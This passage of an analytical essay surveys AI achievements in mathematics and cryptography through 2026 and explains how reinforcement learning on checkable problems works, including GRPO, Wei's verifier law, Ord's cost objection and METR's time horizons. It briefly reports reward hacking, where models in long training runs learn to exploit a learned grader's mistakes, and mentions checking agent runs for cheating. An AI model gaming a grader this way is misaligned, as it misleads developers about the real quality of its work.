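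Roughly one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal, so the 2025 results put AI in the top tenth of contestants but not clearly in the top hundredth. In 2026 AI systems achieved perfect scores, which fewer than one contestant in a hundred manages in most years. The contestants are the best pupils in their countries, so these results are well above the top percentile of school pupils in general. They are weak evidence of how AI compares with professional mathematicians, who rarely work on problems that have a known solution and a time limit of a few hours.

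FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI released before its set of open problems, is closer to professional work. It consists of difficult, unpublished problems with definite answers, which mathematicians wrote for the benchmark. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to Epoch AI, the hardest problems that AI could solve at the end of 2025 were meant to be solvable only by top human experts. The benchmark's problems come from many branches of mathematics, and hardly any individual could solve most of them alone. On problems of this kind, AI has passed the top percentile of mathematicians in breadth and probably in overall score.

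The 6% of FrontierMath problems that the AI failed still matter to the strongest claim. The person who wrote each problem knew how to solve it, so every correctly stated problem in that 6% is one that some human could solve and the AI could not. Some of the failures may be due to mistakes in the problems or their reference answers, as happens with most benchmarks.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

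In 2026 attention moved to unsolved problems. In May an OpenAI model settled a question posed by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the proof the first historically significant one from an AI model. It used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. In August OpenAI announced ten further advances by an unreleased model called Astra.

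These were individual successes without a denominator. OpenAI supplied one on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 papers by an internal model, organised into 372 groups, each on an open problem. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved, and the model had solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% there was a complete proof in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Dividing by the 4,000 problems posed gives much lower rates:

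| Outcome | Approximate number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete proof in Lean | 156 | 3.9% |

The model therefore fully solved about one problem in 17. Leech and colleagues note that even the 9.3% is well below the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three results and revised 14, according to Retraction Watch, cited in *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. The withdrawals hardly affect the full-solution rate, which would be 5.8% even if all three had counted as full solutions.

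The cost was low. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly would cost between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, including the failures. The lower figure is less than a month's pay for a mathematician. The most famous result in the release, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

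The 6% success rate is better than it sounds, because human mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. A fair comparison would require giving the same 4,000 problems to the best 1% of mathematicians for a similar time or at a similar cost. Nobody has done this, but it is hard to believe that they would solve 234 of them with three hours per problem, or even a month.

The choice of problems is a more serious difficulty. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected mathematicians' responses in the first days after the release. One mathematician, Henry Wilton, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. The total of 4,000 gives the overall failure rate, but readers can't tell what the 4,000 represent without knowing how they were selected. OpenAI also published prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders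 can't easily judge how much guidance the model had on the rest.

There is good evidence that the solved problems included hard ones. Xiaolei Wu reviewed the group theory results and found that they covered almost all the major open problems in the field. Leech and colleagues counted solutions to 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance. Language models produced the ranking by comparing problems in pairs, so it is not an expert consensus. Still, a success rate of 18% on these problems would be three times the rate for the 4,000 as a whole.

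An independent test with a fixed set of problems gave a lower rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) started from a list of 652 open problems posed by Erdős, and Bloom picked 68 of them for their interest and difficulty. The researchers gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. This is close to the 3.9% of OpenAI's 4,000 problems with a complete proof in Lean, but the problems and models were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

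### The most-discussed open problems

Another way to avoid a biased choice of problems is to rank them by how much attention mathematicians have given them. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the six months before the beginning of December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

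*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) recorded when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved, and found that they had a half-life of about 117 years. At that rate, about 0.3 out of 100 open conjectures would be resolved in six months, and resolving 32 would take about 65 years. Bergal warns of several biases. For example, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it, and there are few data points for the last hundred years. But djbinder's own history leads to much the same conclusion. It has fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, or less than one a year, so the pace in late 2026 was at least 60 times higher.

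The count is a limited measure of AI's ability. It includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI as well as those that AI solved by itself. Frequent mention in papers also indicates fame more than difficulty, and AI companies have good reason to spend the most effort on famous problems. Only 32 of the 100 problems have been solved, but the other 68 are no evidence against the claim that AI can solve most of what top people can solve, since top people haven't solved them either.

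djbinder found no support for some mathematicians' suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a general conjecture and can sometimes be found by trying a huge number of candidates, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. OpenAI's release has a similar share, 78 out of 372 (21%), by Leech and colleagues' count.

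A related doubt is whether AI can do more than combine known techniques. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had so far applied existing methods, and that developing new theory from nothing would be a significant step. The October results do not clearly go beyond existing methods. Roman Sauer, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems, but still called the solutions deeply creative. He also recalled a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If that is right, most top mathematicians solve most of their problems by combining known techniques, and the doubt concerns only the rare ones who create new theories.

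### Results in mathematics, computer science and cryptography

The most famous result of 2026 was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that every zero, apart from the known ones at the negative even integers, has a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This means that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16 this is 10^14, whereas the full hypothesis reduces it to roughly x^(1/2), or 10^8. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie.

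The full proof came six weeks later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal versions of the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof. Alpöge says that he chose the approach, combining two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. An expert and an AI therefore produced the proof together, and it is not clear that either would have found it alone.

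It is nevertheless strong evidence against one kind of selection, in which AI solves only the famous problems that happen to be easy for it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as observing that one could previously ask whether this was happening. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one whose solution would be a warning sign.

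In theoretical computer science, OpenAI determined how fast large matrices (square tables of numbers) can be multiplied. The ordinary method takes about n^3 steps for two n-by-n matrices, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the October results in computer science and neighbouring fields, includes a method with an exponent of at most 9/4, or 2.25. In November OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent, so 9/4 is exact. Many researchers had expected 2. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the ordinary method takes 10^12 steps and the new one takes 10^9.

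The list also includes ways to multiply integers and compute Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies, in slightly fewer than n log n steps. The gain is tiny. October's method for the Fourier transform replaces the factor log n with log n to the power 0.9999999999999. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but was sure that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

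On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting of much of quantum mechanics, maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the whole space and the zero subspace. The paper constructs a transformation that has no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

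The main result in cryptography is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves its key strength. A key that would have taken 2^128 steps to break, for example, would take about 2^64. Anthropic published the attack in July 2026 and said the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had put it into use.

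### Which claim holds in which field

In mathematics, the results show beyond reasonable doubt that AI can solve some of the problems top humans can solve, and AI has also solved problems that no human had managed to solve. For contest problems and problems with definite answers, like those in FrontierMath, the results also show that AI can solve most of what top humans can.

The evidence for "most" is weaker for the kind of proofs that come up in a mathematician's own research. The most direct test is First Proof, a series of research-level questions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions in the second set right. That is a majority, but with so few questions, even seven correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The test also took place in June 2026, before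 the models behind the October and November results appeared. "Most" is therefore probably true of research proofs by now, but no published test has measured it with enough questions.

The evidence for "some" is as strong in theoretical computer science as in mathematics. Much of the field consists of proving theorems, so the case for "most" partly carries over from mathematics, but OpenAI did not give a separate success rate for the computer science problems among its 4,000. In cryptography, the attack on HAWK establishes only "some". One broken system does not show how many others a model examined without success, or how many of the weaknesses found by the best cryptographers it would also find.

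The results do not show, for any field, that AI can solve every problem top humans can. Even in mathematics, the best system on FrontierMath failed to solve about one problem in 17, though the people who wrote those problems had solved them. The available tests also favour problems that are easy to check. Epoch AI admits that its open problems tend to be concrete for this reason, and that success on them may not carry over to areas of mathematics that depend on building new theories.

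## Why problems with checkable answers yield to training

A quick, reliable check makes a problem convenient for both testing and training AI systems. Nobody has to show the model a solution, so the amount of reinforcement learning depends mainly on how much computing power the developer can afford.

### One round of training

A widely used version of the method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes as follows:

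1. The model writes a group of separate attempts at the same problem. It chooses each word partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average attempts less likely.

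The developer repeats this with other problems and moves on to harder ones as the model improves.

Step 3 gives every attempt a number, its advantage. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and gets 2 right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the number of attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Some software divides by one fewer, which gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

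| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success among seven failures, or a single failure among seven successes, therefore has a large effect on the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the attempts have the same result.

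In step 4, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour slightly more likely too. This effect matters less over many problems, since useful steps appear in correct attempts more often than pointless ones. The software also limits how far one update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

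The model learns nothing from a group with no correct attempt, because every reward is 0 and no attempt scores above or below the average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this happens most often on the hardest problems, from which the model has most to learn. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 8 contains no success 92% of the time (0.99^8). With 64 attempts, the number that DeepSeek used in 2024, the figure is still 53%.

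The order of the problems therefore matters. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of 8 attempts with no correct answer falls from 92% to 43%, and the model can begin to learn from the hard problem directly. A problem that the model always solves is also useless for training, because all its attempts are equally good.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method at a much larger scale. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. This stage of training used no worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants.

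The checkers were simple programs. For mathematics, they compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming, they ran its code on test cases. In 2024 DeepSeek had used a neural network as the grader, but it gave this up for reasoning problems because it found that in long training runs models learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

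### From computing power to solved problems

Longer thinking, one of Todd's four drivers of progress, turns extra computing power into better answers. R1-Zero learned to think longer without being instructed to. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and it began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in the run, the length and accuracy of the answers jumped.

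The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale* that, across a variety of models and benchmarks, letting a model think about 100 times longer often raises its score from roughly 20% to 80%, though some models level off sooner. A model that had not learned to use the extra length would gain much less, because it would repeat itself or lose track of the problem.

Repeated attempts also help, but without a reliable checker users need some other way to choose among the answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Helen Toner writes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the ARC puzzles by making 1,024 attempts at each one, and that OpenAI did not disclose how it chose among them.

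Proof assistants such as Lean are the best checkers available for mathematics. They are stricter than a check of the final answer, which a model can get right through bad reasoning or luck. They also let developers train models on theorems that nobody has proved, since they can check a proof without a known solution to compare it with.

The weak point is the formal statement of the theorem, which someone has to write first. A proof assistant can't check whether the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. If its assumptions accidentally contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and a model may find a valid proof of no interest. Software tests have a similar weakness, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests leave out.

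### Wei's claim about checking

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to the ease of checking the result. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A task suits training best when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and they can rank solutions from worse to better. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties.

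A similar idea appears in a 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne, which Erdil (2025) quotes in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. They argued that computers would do best at problems with measurable criteria for success, because a programmer had to write rules for every situation. Machine learning removed that need, but Erdil thinks clear criteria may still matter because they make reinforcement learning easier.

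Wei's own evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But he notes that it would be hard to popularize a benchmark without a fast, objective check, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. The record shows that AI solved easy-to-check tasks, but not that it solved them sooner than others because they were easy to check.

For training, how easily an answer can be checked matters more than whether there is one correct answer. A poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, yet a program can check most such constraints instantly. Toner points out that whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find it. Checking an answer can also take longer than producing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a minute, but finding out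 whether it improves people's health takes years, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

A model can be trained on a task even when checking an answer is no easier than finding it. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes as long to check as to do. But a computer can produce the right answers in advance with very little computation, and a developer can then train on them. Wei makes the same point about competition problems, which become trivial to check once someone has an answer key.

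Training wouldn't break a strong cipher, even though anyone can check a proposed key immediately. A wrong key gives no hint about the right one, so all of the model's attempts would fail and it would learn nothing from them. The problem fails Wei's fifth condition because the check can't rank wrong keys. He suggests getting a graded score from a right-or-wrong check by averaging over many examples, but that wouldn't help here because every attempt would score zero.

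AI can fail to solve a problem even when a computer can check the answer. Lean could check a proof of any of the 68 Erdős problems in the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, but GPT-6 Astra solved only two. Wei's prediction allows for such failures because it covers only solvable problems and gives AI a few years to solve them, which also makes it hard to refute. It is more useful as a claim that, among tasks that are similarly hard for people, AI will do better at those that are easier to check.

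Software engineering (SWE) offers a test of that version. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026 by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, estimates that, at a 50% success rate, AI could complete tasks about 20 times longer when they were easy to check and needed few new ideas than when they came from a more ordinary mix like METR's. The author had expected a factor of about four. These are one researcher's estimates, based partly on private trials, but the gap would remain even if they were considerably wrong.

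Checkable answers help as much when a model is being used as when it is being trained. An AI agent can write a set of tests for its program, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so most mistakes only delay it. Redwood Research distinguishes tasks that the AI can check while it works from tasks that only its developers can check during training. It finds a much larger gap between these two kinds than between the second kind and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. This fits the hospital coding results of Soni and colleagues. A developer could train a model on an archive of coded cases, but a model coding a new patient's record has no correct codes to check its work against.

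Ease of checking is not enough, though. On two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, the author's AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code was poor. A third task, improving a piece of AI research that experts had already optimised, was also easy and cheap to check. The agents made at most a little over a week's progress on it, because they were bad at finding promising ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

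### Whether training adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this kind of training doesn't teach models to solve new problems. They compared trained models with the base models they were built from, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

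Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its average is 11%, but in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. Training might raise its success rate on A to 80% and reduce its rate on B to zero. The average rises to 40%, but the model can now solve only A, however often it tries. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

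They also found that the base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved, and that the base models assigned a high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the training makes good solutions more frequent, but that the base model could already produce them. Training a small model to imitate a stronger one's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

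Lucky guesses could account for some of the base models' success, but they explain little of it on the math problems that Yue and colleagues checked. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would find the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems from a school mathematics set and to five of the six clear cases from AIME. Code that passes a full set of tests is also hard to produce by guessing.

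Even if the finding is right, raising the frequency of good solutions can create an ability that the base model lacked in practice. Suppose a project has ten parts and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the whole project in one attempt out of ten billion. A trained model that gets each part right 80% of the time succeeds in about one attempt out of nine. The base model could match this only if something checked each part separately.

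Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied what training changes in a small model that solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems at the first attempt before training and 19.3% after it. They had the base model write solutions but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to recover 35% of the gain.

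These results partly support Yue and colleagues, because the base model could write 96% of a good solution by itself. But it couldn't reliably make the right choices at the decisive points. Zhang and colleagues also tried favouring the solutions to which the base model gave the highest probability. This helped on easier problems but brought no consistent gain on AIME, so the training does more than make the base model's most probable solutions even more probable.

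The loss of variety may also be avoidable. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The mixture used more computing power per attempt because it ran both models at every token.

Cai and colleagues tried to expand the range of problems a model can solve. They gave each of five small models 256 attempts at every problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then showed it a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, trained it with ordinary GRPO, and repeated the process for three rounds in all. On average, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. With ordinary GRPO alone, it was 0.5 points lower, much as Yue and colleagues would predict.

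This shows that the limit can be raised, but doing so took a stronger model to learn from, which the developers of the best models don't have. They would have to rely on human solutions, or on easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. All these studies used small models and short training runs by the standards of the leading companies. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a larger scale would change the result.

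What AI systems can solve matters more to the forecast than where the ability comes from. The systems that proved previously unproved theorems in 2026 had evidently not copied the proofs from people. If their base models could already have produced those proofs in a tiny fraction of attempts, then the limit that Yue and colleagues describe is beyond what top humans had achieved.

### Ord's objection about cost

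Ord accepts that reinforcement learning works but argues that it uses computing power very inefficiently. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times more computing power to think with raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take roughly 10,000 times more training. In OpenAI's chart for o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which is consistent with this estimate.

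Such increases were affordable at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. If it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies that total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point in October 2025. He estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require about a million times more reinforcement learning, which nobody could pay for. Further progress would then have to come mostly from longer thinking, which users would pay for every time they ran the model.

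*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an Oxford AIGI article from the same month, gives a possible reason. In pretraining, a model can learn up to about 3 bits of information from each token, even late in the process. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens before receiving a single right-or-wrong verdict, which provides at most 1 bit. That is about 30,000 times less information per token, or about 3 million times less for tasks that take a million tokens. A verdict provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, and at a 1% success rate it provides about 0.08 bits on average.

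The article gives reasons not to take these ratios at face value. A score for partial success carries more information than a pass-or-fail result. One bit about whether a solution works may also be more useful than many bits about the wording of a hasty online comment.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies to the argument about scaling. It agrees that harder tasks usually need longer and therefore more expensive output, but considers the figure of 10,000 uncertain. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study Epoch AI cites, an improved training recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computing power, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

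Research on the shape of these curves makes long extrapolations look doubtful in either direction. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as training grows. They rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off at a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the curve as

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

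where C is the computing power used for training, R_0 the starting score, A the ceiling, B the steepness and C_mid the point halfway up. Predictions from such curves were highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the computing power used to fit them, but varied more for programming and planning. Ord's argument extends a line by a factor of a million. An optimist who expects another 10,000-fold increase to bring the same gains as the last one has much the same problem.

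Epoch AI also doubts that the high cost of thinking will last. One OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while another reached that score in December with 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small, cheap models tend to do better on them than in real use.

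AI improved more in the year after Ord wrote than his argument suggested. The best score on FrontierMath more than doubled, even though reinforcement learning by then took up most of the training budget. Better pretraining, better methods and longer thinking all contributed, so Ord may still be right about the efficiency of reinforcement learning itself. But the forecast requires only that AI can solve the problems, and someone has to pay only once to find a proof. Ord's objection has more force for everyday work, where users pay for each new task.

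### Beyond automatic grading

Toner, an AI policy researcher, asks how many fields besides mathematics and programming allow automatic grading of hard problems, and how far the gains from those fields spread to others. AI could keep advancing quickly if many fields allow such grading, because developers could train on them directly. It could also do so if the gains spread widely, since direct training in the other fields would then be unnecessary.

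An obvious way to extend this training to more fields is to use a language model as the grader. The grader doesn't need to be able to do the task, just as someone who can't design a logo can often tell a good one from a bad one. A language model can grade almost anything, but its verdict isn't guaranteed to reflect real quality. DeepSeek used such trained graders to make R1 more helpful in general conversation. It added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. Toner also suggests letting the users of AI agents mark each task as a success or a failure, but this requires agents that are already good enough for many people to use.

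Published results suggest that gains from training spread easily to similar tasks and less easily to distant ones. In 2024 DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics questions in English, and the model's score on Chinese school mathematics problems rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. R1-Zero, which was trained on mathematics, programming and logic, also did well on graduate-level science questions. But it was weak at writing and at answering general questions, and DeepSeek needed further stages of training to produce R1.

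Ord expects this pattern to become stronger. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became far better than people at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining gave language models their breadth because it covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen. He thinks that if a growing share of progress comes from reinforcement learning, a high score on a chosen task will be weaker evidence of the model's ability at other tasks.

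Toner guessed in 2025 that developers would find automatic checks for some more fields, but only for a small share of what people want AI to do. She expected the gains to spread far enough that a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples would produce excellent results in many other areas.

The evidence from Redwood Research is less favourable to the second part of that guess. A researcher there found that AI had quite poor judgement in many fields, that its judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent, and that good judgement in one field carried over poorly to others. The researcher could sometimes compensate by using more computing power to have agents carry out a research project much more thoroughly than a person would. Much of the extra work had little value, but the agents still completed parts of straightforward projects that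 would have taken a person a day to a few weeks.

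## How the rate of progress is measured and projected

Todd extended the trend in METR's time horizon to forecast that AI would manage projects of several weeks by the end of 2028, and many later forecasts rely on the same measure. The premise that measured progress is fast and steady therefore depends heavily on how METR measures it and how far anyone can safely extend the trend.

### METR's time horizon

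*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It indicates how difficult a task the model can do and has little to do with how long the model takes. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

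METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with everything needed to do it, and a program can score the result. A long task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complex system counts as a long task when each repair exposes a new fault.

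METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so two hours and eight hours average to four. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. The professionals are new to the project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer.

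Next, the model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success on a task of human length T. One can write it as

P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^k),

where H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which works out as H / 4^(1/k). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a k of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and about 36% of ten-hour tasks.

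If a model made errors at a constant rate per step and never repaired them, its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Real success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

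METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could make the result unreliable. Extending the curve above would put the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or under two minutes for a model with a five-hour 50% horizon. Nobody has the data to check this estimate.

The main limitation of METR's time horizons as evidence for the forecast about top humans is the comparison group. METR's professionals are skilled but not selected as the best 1% of their field, and task lengths are based on the times of those who finished. A task that takes most engineers a week may not require anything that only an exceptional engineer could do. A longer time horizon therefore shows that AI can complete longer tasks, but does not directly show that it can solve problems that defeat ordinary professionals. The results in mathematics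 are much better evidence of that ability.

### From seven months to under four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the same paper, reports the original result that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates after expanding its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR also removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and moved its tests to different software, which made little difference.

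The new tasks changed the recent trend but not the long one:

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges in brackets are METR's error bars. The long-run figure for 228 tasks hardly changed, partly because it still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the earlier estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models themselves are the same.

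METR published another collection of tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had given a much lower median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The models did much worse on the judgement tasks in the new collection.

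A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the original seven months but longer than the 89 days that METR had calculated in January for models since 2024. The figures therefore fit better with a single change of pace around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, followed by roughly steady growth, than with a trend that keeps getting faster. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, and a 3.6-month one multiplies it by 10.

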